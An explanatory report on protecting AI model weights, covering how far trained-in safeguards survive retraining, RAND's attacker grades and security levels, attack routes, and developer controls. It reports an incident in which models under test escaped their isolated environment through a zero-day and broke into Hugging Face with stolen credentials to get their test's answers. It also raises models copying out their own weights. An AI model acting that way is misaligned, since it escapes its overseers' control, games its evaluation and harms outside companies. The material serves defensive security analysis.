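The durability figures from different studies are hard to compare. Whole-document filtering lasted for 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test but resisted 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, roughly 3,000 times as many. The studies used different subjects, model sizes, filters and definitions of recovery, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one of them applies to its own model.

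### What built-in safeguards can and cannot protect

Even if nobody could undo the filtering, a model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds less in this case, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. Another method, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, partly prevented models from using supplied information. But none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

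Filtering also works best for knowledge found in identifiable documents. A model's skill at finding software flaws presumably comes in large part from its skill at programming, and developers are unlikely to filter programming out of the training data.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data also conflicts with trusted access. If a developer wants to sell a dangerous ability to vetted customers, some version of the model has to have it, and a thief can steal that version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, then letting the model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A thief would then need to steal the database as well as the weights.

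Russinovich instead accepts that attackers will remove the refusals. He trains the model so that, once this happens, it gives fluent answers that contain a serious mistake. The defence met his criteria in seven of the eight models he tested. In those seven, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a mistake that would make the procedure fail, according to an automated judge. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence, although a human expert's assessments suggested the true gain was about half as large.

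An attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones may find a model defended this way useless. But repeated attempts recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one defended model and 62.5% on another. Further training on hazardous material also undid much of the defence. The defence fails completely if the attacker can get the original, undefended model, which a thief inside a developer's network might well find stored near the defended copy.

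On present evidence, built-in safeguards make a stolen model harder to misuse, but not enough to make theft acceptable. They might stop an amateur who has downloaded leaked weights and doesn't know how to train a model. But a group that can break into a leading AI company can probably also find a few hundred dollars and someone with the skills to restore the dangerous capability. It can then pass the altered model on to amateurs.

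### What a thief still needs

Stolen weights are useless without hardware to run them. Rescorla notes that the cheapest models can run on ordinary laptops, while the most capable ones need specialised chips. A stolen model the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each at one byte per weight, and using it would take somewhat more memory. Renting 35 chips would cost about $140 an hour, or $100,000 a month, at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100.

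Most individuals couldn't afford the hardware to run a stolen model, but a criminal group or a state could. It costs far less than training a model, which Rescorla puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Serving millions of customers takes much more hardware, but a thief with one project in mind doesn't need to do that.

The thief also needs engineers. Popular open-weight models come with instructions and free software to run them, but a private model doesn't, so she must also steal the code that runs it or work out how to rebuild it. Splitting a very large model across dozens of chips takes some skill, as does retraining it without damaging it.

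Someone who steals the weights may also lack some of the developer's advantages. Google expects AI to speed up AI research through systems that combine several models with the company's own ways of working, rather than through a single model. It cites this as a reason not to require the most expensive security for models at that level. The argument is weaker for a model that can do most of the dangerous work on its own.

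Finally, the thief needs whatever the model can't provide. A group that wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and the model may give it wrong advice. All these requirements reduce the number of people who could use stolen weights themselves. They help less if the thief sells access to the model or posts the weights online, because other people can then supply the missing hardware and skills.

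### Why a theft cannot be recalled

If a developer releases an unsafe version of a model that runs on servers it controls, it can switch that version off within hours. It can't switch off a stolen copy, because the copy doesn't need those servers and sends nothing back to them. The thief can make more copies at almost no cost, so even if the police seize one, nobody can be sure that no others exist.

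Rescorla observes that attackers may eventually remove the safeguards from a released model that everyone considered safe when it came out, because attack methods keep improving while the released weights stay the same. This also applies to a stolen model, so its built-in safeguards have to withstand every technique that anyone discovers for as long as the model remains dangerous.

Events after a theft may limit the harm, though they don't restore the developer's control over the model. Defenders can fix the software flaws that the stolen model finds, and newer models will eventually make it less valuable. The developer can also warn the people most at risk if it knows about the theft.

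### Jailbreaks don't require stolen weights

Deployment safeguards depend on weight security, but not the other way around. Even if nobody could ever copy or alter the weights, the would-be attacker with the science degree would be no worse off, because the server would still use them to answer his questions.

Rescorla doubts that jailbreaking will become hard soon, if ever. A developer therefore can't make up for weak classifiers by spending more on weight security. Strong classifiers don't make up for weak security either, because a capable thief can still easily steal the weights.

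Weight theft is more severe than a jailbreak. A jailbreaker gets some answers, often worse than the model's usual ones, and may lose access at any time, while a thief has the whole model permanently. Jailbreaks are probably more common, though, since anyone with an account can attempt one.

Data filtering is unusual because it helps against both jailbreaks and weight theft. A model can't easily provide information it never learned. Russinovich's defence does nothing against an ordinary jailbreak, since it takes effect only after someone has removed the refusals from the weights.

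### Routes to harm and the safeguards against them

Theft and jailbreaks are the clearest cases, but other routes to harm involve both kinds of safeguard. For example, if an intruder alters the weights on the developer's own servers, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests. Separate classifiers will still check its answers unless the intruder has altered them too. A probe may be less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, and a tampered model is in effect a new version.

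An employee might steal the weights, or ask an unreleased model for help without copying anything. A model acting on its own could also copy its weights out, or do damage with the tools and permissions it already has. The table shows what each kind of safeguard does about each route.

| Route to harm | Weight security | Deployment mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the served model | Does nothing, because the user never needs the weights | Main defence: refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans |
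| Someone steals the weights | Main defence, until the copy is complete | Only safeguards trained into the weights remain, and retraining can undo them |
| An intruder alters the weights on the developer's servers | Main defence: limits who can change the weights and helps detect changes | Refusals may disappear; separate classifiers and logs still work if the intruder leaves them alone |
| An insider misuses the model | Can stop an employee from copying the weights, but not from asking harmful questions with legitimate access | Can block or record harmful requests, if the developer applies these controls to its own staff |
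| The model takes harmful actions itself | Can stop it from copying out its own weights | Training, monitoring and limits on its tools can restrict its other actions |
| The developer publishes the weights | Protects them only until publication | Only safeguards trained into the weights remain, and anyone can try to undo them |

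## Who might steal weights, by which routes, and the five security levels

How hard it is to protect weights depends on who is trying to steal them. When METR compared frontier frameworks in August 2024, every developer had promised to secure the weights of its more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. To make that promise specific, a developer needs a scale for grading thieves. The usual one comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND. They interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for records of real attacks. The report covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not tampering.

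### Five grades of attacker

Nevo and colleagues call the resources behind an attack its operational capacity (OC). The figures below are rough upper limits for each OC grade.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Backing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
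| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

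The grades describe operations rather than groups, so one group can run operations at several grades. A skilled criminal gang operates at OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, and at OC3 only when it concentrates on one target. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer worried about a foreign government therefore has to consider how much that government wants its weights.

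Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A senior researcher who decides to steal a model has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because defending against either takes similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The budget also grows unevenly between grades, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A system that can withstand a $10 million operation might well fail against a $50 million one, which is still far below the OC5 budget.

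### Nine categories of attack

Nevo and colleagues list 38 routes to the weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. They included a route if they found a case where it had worked, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Most of the historical cases below come from the appendix that RAND (2024) published with the report.

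**Running unauthorized code** means making a computer follow the attacker's instructions, usually by exploiting a flaw in its software. The four routes in this category differ in how well known the flaw is. The easiest route targets machines whose owners haven't installed an available fix. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Harder routes use flaws that nobody has fully fixed, or zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The hardest route requires a large, steady supply of zero-days.

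An attacker can **compromise existing credentials** and log in as someone else by tricking that person, guessing their password or finding it exposed. In 2022 a hacker got into Uber by sending deceptive messages to a particular person, and used similar deception to get past the second login check.

**Undermining the access control system.** Attackers can also target the system that decides who may log in or read a file. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. They produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. States can do this more patiently. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption machines it sold.

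**Bypassing the security system.** Strong protection for the main copy of a file achieves little if an unprotected copy exists elsewhere. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held the airport's patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. An AI developer's equivalent might be a forgotten backup, or a temporary copy that a researcher meant to delete.

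Three of the five AI-specific attacks exploit weaknesses in machine-learning software, for example with prompts that make a model run the attacker's code. The other two use the model's answers, either to calculate its weights (model extraction) or to train an imitation (distillation). Researchers have extracted one small part of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. RAND's experts disagreed about extracting a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

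**Nontrivial access to data or networks.** Attackers can sometimes reach computers that have no internet connection, or pick up signals that equipment gives off by accident. The CIA once studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then detected them with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Many experts think such signals carry too little information to copy a set of weights, but the signals could reveal the key that decrypts the weights.

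**Unauthorized physical access** is the largest category, with seven routes ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of the device it's plugged into.

**Supply chain attacks.** A developer depends on other companies' equipment, software and services, and attackers may get in through any of them. Attackers reached the US retailer Target by first breaking into its heating and ventilation contractor. Real attacks often combine categories, and RAND files this case under stolen credentials because the attackers used the contractor's access to Target's network.

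An attacker using **human intelligence** can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. An employee may also act alone. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

A developer can't make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. For example, excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed engineer.

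### Estimating who can use which route

Nevo and colleagues scored each route from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The table shows six of the 38 routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
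| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an accomplice hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND says individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which helps to explain their scores. An OC1 attacker has $1,000 and a few days, so he can't buy one and is unlikely to find one. His chance is at most 20%. An OC2 attacker has a 20–40% chance, since he could spend his whole budget on one of the cheapest or spend several weeks looking for his own. An OC3 group has up to $1 million and ten professionals who can search for months, which raises the chance to 60–80%. At OC4 and OC5 the chance is above 80%, since states routinely collect zero-days and reuse them across operations.

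These are the experts' estimates for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, not the chances of stealing a frontier model. If the route was an attack on a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A theft that took three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would succeed about 34% of the time.

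Repeated attempts raise the chance of theft. If an attack has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that attracts many attackers therefore faces more danger than any single score indicates.

The scores are fairly weak evidence. Nevo and colleagues collected estimates, showed the experts provisional scores, and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the final scores roughly represent the middle of their opinions rather than a calculated average. Nevo and colleagues overruled an expert only when documented attacks contradicted the expert's claim.

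The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical attacks, supply chains and spies. Any scores that are wrong may well be too low, because the public record leaves out most of what states do. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In the full table, nine routes score 1 for every grade up to OC3 but higher for at least one state grade, although the report's text gives the number as eight. They include armed break-ins, hidden weaknesses planted in security products, and accomplices who apply for jobs. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against any of them.

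### What the security levels claim

The five security levels (SL) correspond to the five grades of attacker.

| Level | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
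| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) |

The higher security levels offer weaker assurances. Even a system that reaches SL4 will fail to stop some OC4 operations, and one successful theft is enough because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would hold. SL2 offers no assurance against insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

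Each security level is defined by which attackers will probably fail to steal the weights. For each level, Nevo and colleagues also drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures they estimate are the minimum needed to reach that level. In general, a measure against a particular route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below.

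A developer could complete the whole list and still fall short of the level, for example because its security team doesn't know about a copy of the weights. It could also reach the level by other means. The researchers describe their benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they don't say which models need which level.

In a later report, RAND studied how industries such as nuclear power and chemicals get companies to follow security rules. It identified four necessary elements: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The security levels provide, at most, a draft of the requirements. They give outsiders no way to check a company's claim that it has reached SL3.

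The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details for SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that some of the necessary technology might take around five years to develop and install. It also judged that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, said in 2025 that it was still unclear whether a developer could serve a model at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first version, sets out detailed requirements, but building a data centre that meets them is much harder than writing them down.

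### Where the leading developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rated frontier companies at broadly SL3. It cites two measures at Anthropic that go some way towards SL4. One allows only approved software to run, and the other limits how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic enforces that limit in its network, but the SL4 benchmark calls for limits built into hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but has published less about them.

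The two estimates suggest modest progress, but neither rests on a published audit. They also come from different people, so they may differ only because one was more generous. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on the theft of research ideas, uses the same five grades of attacker. It is more cautious, saying only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are at least several years away from even a minimal version of SL5, the highest level.

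Several public lapses are evidence against the more generous estimates. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. A month earlier, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the same model, and Anthropic then accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these lapses required a sophisticated attacker. Two of them almost exactly match routes on RAND's list, which includes suppliers with access and incorrect configurations.

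However, developers usually guard their weights more closely than their blog drafts, so these lapses are indirect evidence about weight security. If the leading companies are at about SL3, they can probably stop most criminals but not an ordinary operation by a competent intelligence agency.

### Known leaks and thefts

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its private weights as of early October 2026. The closest cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, that irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

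Other known incidents involved access to private information or to a model, but not theft of the weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model, but the published account doesn't describe them copying its weights.

This record offers little reassurance, because a thief who wants to use a model secretly has reason to hide the theft, and the developer may never find out. RAND cites an earlier study of zero-days in which a median of five years passed between one party finding a flaw and an outsider noticing it. State hackers also tend to stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. The record is better evidence about thieves who would have posted the weights online, since many people would probably have noticed.

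### What more capable AI adds to the attacker's side

The feasibility scores date from 2024, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes as likely to shift very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific routes. They didn't mark the zero-day routes, where some of the most striking progress has come.

In May 2025, Thiergart reported as a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. By July 2026, models could do considerably more. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, in an isolated environment. The only way out was a service that supplied software packages. The models found a zero-day in that service, gained further privileges, and moved between machines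 until they reached the internet.

They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. They used stolen credentials and more zero-days to run their own code on its servers and get into its production database. In RAND's terms, the models combined at least three routes: individual zero-days, compromised credentials and the expansion of illegitimate access.

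The incident is strong evidence that models can carry out long attacks on real companies, but it may be weaker evidence about the risk of weight theft. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, whereas an outside attacker would first have to get past the safeguards on the public versions. The defences may also have been weak. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* quotes Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who studies security, as saying that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate sandbox. But the first half of the attack took place inside a frontier developer's own research systems, so weak defences there would themselves be a concern.

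*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Benchmark tasks are easier than breaking into a well-defended company, so neither figure directly shows how much easier it has become to steal weights. But because exploits now follow so quickly, a company that takes two weeks to install a fix is exposed for almost all of that time, whereas in 2022 it was fairly safe.

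More capable AI probably does most to narrow the gaps between the lower grades of attacker. OC3 attackers differ from OC2 attackers mainly in having more skilled labour, and a model that can find flaws and link them together supplies some of that labour cheaply. One competent person with such a model may be able to run an operation that used to take a team of ten. AI adds much less to states' distinctive advantages, such as legal cover, wiretaps, physical break-ins and agents who apply for jobs. Developers that planned for criminals at the 2024 standard should therefore expect criminal attackers to be more numerous and more capable.

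Defenders benefit from the same models, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave a limited group of them early access to its cybersecurity model. The classifiers that block hacking requests on public models also help protect weights by denying thieves some of the best tools, but they don't stop a thief from using an open-weight model.

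## Controls on access to weights and on the machines that hold them

To guard its weights, a developer has to know where every copy is. During training, the weights are on the chips of a large cluster, and the training program saves a copy at intervals in case something breaks. The finished weights go into storage. Software then loads them onto the servers that answer requests (inference servers), which may be in many data centres owned by other companies.

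Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CLOAKLM* that serving a model exposes its weights in ways that training doesn't. Training tends to run on a few closely managed clusters, and the weights keep changing until it ends. A deployed model's weights stay unchanged for long periods in the memory of chips that the developer often rents, so a thief has more places to look and more time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on the company's model weights. These are only a selection, since Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls to meet its stricter Security Standard. Most of the ten apply at several stages between the training cluster and the inference server, but each matters most at one stage.

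### The training cluster and the laptops that reach it

Researchers work on the training cluster from their laptops, and a laptop is usually easier to break into than a data centre. Five of Anthropic's ten controls deal mainly with stolen logins and infected laptops.

Staff log in with hardware security keys, small physical devices that respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker can use. Such a key would probably have stopped the hacker who talked his way past Uber's second login check in 2022. But the key protects only the login. After the employee logs in, malware on the laptop can still steal the session token, the data that identifies the user to the server.

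Anthropic has three controls that make a stolen token or password less useful. Only approved devices that the company manages can log in to systems containing weights, so a password taken from an employee's home computer isn't enough. Servers also reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

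An attacker can get around the device and network checks by working through the employee's own laptop. An hour of access may also be long enough to steal the weights. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte, and copying two terabytes in an hour requires about 4.4 gigabits per second, an ordinary connection speed inside a data centre. The one-hour limit is much more useful alongside an egress limit, which is also on Anthropic's list.

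The fifth control is a software allowlist, which lets employees' devices run only programs the company has approved. This stops most malware that arrives as a new program. In 2025 Anthropic claimed only that its allowlist and attack-detection software block less sophisticated malware. A more sophisticated attacker could exploit a flaw in an approved program or hide malicious code in one of its updates.

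Someone who can change the code that handles the weights may be able to steal them without a researcher's login. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a named team responsible for critical parts. These rules make it harder to insert code that copies the weights elsewhere, but a reviewer can still miss a well-disguised change. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, so an attacker who can fool Claude faces one fewer obstacle.

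### Stored weights

Encrypting the stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who obtains the key or logs in as someone allowed to use it. The developer therefore has to limit the number of copies and the number of people who can open them.

RAND treats moving all copies onto a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls, and includes it at SL2. Anthropic uses cloud providers' permission systems to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. This stops an attacker with a valid account from sending the file directly to his own storage account, and an employee from accidentally leaving a copy outside the perimeter. The rule doesn't affect copies that already exist elsewhere, and an administrator who can edit it can presumably switch it off. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers'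 own laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back.

Anthropic also uses two-party authorization. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request, and the permission expires after a limited time. One stolen account or one dishonest employee is therefore less likely to expose the weights.

Two-party authorization fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves requests without checking them. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop could also wait for a genuine approval and then use the open session. Inference servers have to load the weights too, presumably without a person approving each load, so an attacker might target the automated account that does this. Anthropic withheld part of its description of two-party authorization for safety reasons.

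RAND would go further and stop most authorized staff from reading the weights directly. People who run, test or fine-tune a model rarely need to see them. At SL3, they work through a software interface designed to make the weights hard to copy. The interface has as little code behind it as possible, because any flaw in that code could give a thief access to the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that good interfaces would ease the conflict, since a company could let many people use a model while very few could copy it.

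### Inference servers

Inference servers have to receive requests from the public, so the developer can't disconnect them. But it can divide its network into segments, so that breaking into a less sensitive system doesn't lead directly to the machines with the weights. This slows an attacker who is already inside, but it can fail wherever segments remain connected. In the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the models got out through the only service their environment could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more mundane failure, in which Claude models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

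Monitoring is meant to catch attackers who get past the other controls. Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, and software looks for unusual patterns in them. The company also sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that an honest employee has no reason to touch. Monitoring can catch an insider whose access is valid. It is less useful against a thief who behaves like an ordinary user, or who finishes copying the weights before anyone responds to the alert.

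Exceptions can weaken any of these controls. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some people or systems were exempt from some rules at the time, though Anthropic didn't say how many.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, says the report lists the same ten kinds of control. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but redacted the caveats and didn't say which six. This is a reasonable way to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders can't judge how serious the limitations are.

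### Staff, suppliers and buildings

A spy hired by the company is given an approved laptop and a hardware key. Vetting can catch some spies, but it can't identify the honest employees who will later fall into debt or become angry with their employer. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore includes an ongoing insider threat programme, training, and a way for staff to report security risks.

Security also takes people. Anthropic's 2025 standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on it, and the company reported 5.2%, counting related roles.

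Suppliers can expose the weights without meaning to. Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, scans the outside software that its programs depend on, and uses digital signatures to check that nobody has tampered with a program between writing and installation. These checks work well against counterfeit parts and altered software, but less well if an attacker gets into a trusted supplier, because the supplier may then sign the malicious version itself. Jain and colleagues cite the back door in XZ Utils, a software package, as an example of how one compromised component can give attackers access to otherwise isolated machines.

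Physical protection is meant to stop people from stealing equipment or attaching devices to it. Anthropic has layered security at its offices, manages visitors and destroys old storage media securely. For data centres, RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for guards or locks at all times and regular searches for intruders and unauthorized devices. Guards don't stop authorized technicians, however. Anthropic serves its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so many of the people with physical access to the machines work for other companies.

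Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, logs of who did what, and approval before anyone deploys a model. These controls help if the partner enforces them, but if the partner tries to steal the weights, Anthropic needs a defence that works against the owner of the machine.

### Why weights must be decrypted, and confidential computing

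Model weights have to be decrypted on the inference server, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large language model. The weights then stay readable in the chip's memory for as long as the server is running the model.

Confidential computing controls what can read the weights on the machines that hold them. The processor sets aside a protected area and produces a signed statement of what software is running in it. The developer's key server checks this statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version. The weights are then decrypted inside the protected area, which the hypervisor (the cloud company's program for dividing one machine among several customers) can't read. On Nvidia's recent chips, data is also encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the AI chip.

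Confidential computing would stop a cloud administrator who tries to read the weights through software, and someone who taps the connection between two chips. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. RAND included it in the SL4 benchmark but judged that it wasn't yet ready for production use.

Confidential computing has several gaps. Jain and colleagues note that the hardware controls who may read the AI chip's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because encrypting and decrypting at every access would be too slow. Someone who physically probes the memory or gets around the chip's built-in software might still read the weights. The protection also covers only the group of chips that support it. If a model runs across many racks, traffic between them can travel outside the protected area, and a single machine without the feature breaks the guarantee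 for the whole system. Jain and colleagues estimate from earlier measurements that the protection adds a delay of about 10–20%, and they say that most models run without it.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, scatters the weights in memory but leaves them readable. Software for running models normally places each layer's weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each part of the model begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and spreads their weights across randomly chosen two-megabyte pages of memory. It also fills the idle capacity of the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data through it.

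The researchers first tested an attack in which another machine copies the AI chip's memory. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's design and had one correct answer. The attacker tried different arrangements of the copied pieces, looking for one that made the model give that answer. Without CloakLM, the attack recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it couldn't recover even 64 megabytes in the same time. This isn't surprising, because 64 megabytes fills 32 memory pages, which can be arranged in about 3 × 10^35 ways.

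They also tested an attack that records traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, but simulated the recording because they didn't have the necessary hardware. The attack perfectly copied a small image classifier that sorts images into two groups with about 90% accuracy. When the layers were shuffled, the copy was right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

CloakLM adds little overhead. Shuffling the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the researchers measured no slowdown in answers when they reshuffled only every thousand or so steps. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the time needed to load a model.

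These results are fairly weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined thief. The attacker in the memory test still has all the model's weights, and he might be able to rebuild the model piece by piece without trying every order, by looking for pages that fit together, perhaps using statistical patterns in the weights. The researchers didn't test this kind of attack, and they say that determined attackers may eventually get around their defence. The largest model they used had 30 billion weights, far fewer than many frontier models.

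CloakLM also relies on the main processor, the operating system and the hypervisor being secure, since anyone who controls them can find out where each page went. It is useful against a neighbouring customer or someone tapping the hardware, but much less useful against the cloud company, which may control the hypervisor in a rented data centre.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND's benchmarks show how much more a developer would need against state attackers. The table compares some of the requirements.

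| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with output limits built into hardware | A completely isolated network |
| Ways to reach the weights | Software interface that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for every outside connection | Very few connections to the isolated network |
| Buildings | Guards or locks, and searches for intruders and devices | More guards, a log of all access, and no devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone who enters |
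| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Audits of the code in all hardware used on devices | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Staff and investors | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests of staff, and vetting of investors | Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An intelligence agency may know of many flaws that nobody else has found, and could use one to bypass a limit enforced by a program. A physical device that can't send data faster than a certain rate is much harder to defeat remotely.

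An attacker with a 30% chance of breaking each layer of security around the weights would get through two independent layers 9% of the time, four about 0.8% of the time, and eight about once in 15,000 attempts. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator with access to all of them, which would make the attacker's chance of success much higher.

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels do, and possibly to require a different data centre design. At SL5, engineers might take longer to fix a serious fault in a running service, because they would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture.

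Thiergart identified further problems in adapting government methods to AI companies. US security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are foreigners whom they can't easily replace. Strict rules that let each person know only part of a project would slow research too much. Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Her assessment was informal, but people who have worked on classified projects would recognise most of these problems.

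### Why SL5 needs government help

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and said that achieving all of it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the equipment SL5 requires doesn't exist. Banks and other companies already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key on request but never reveal it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI models that would hold the weights and return only answers. Without one, a developer may struggle to keep weights isolated while serving customers.

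Other requirements depend on government resources that companies mostly lack. The SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for some of its most secret information. A developer would also need to know how the best foreign intelligence services operate, and much of this is classified. Companies can hire former intelligence officers, but that probably isn't a full substitute for current intelligence.

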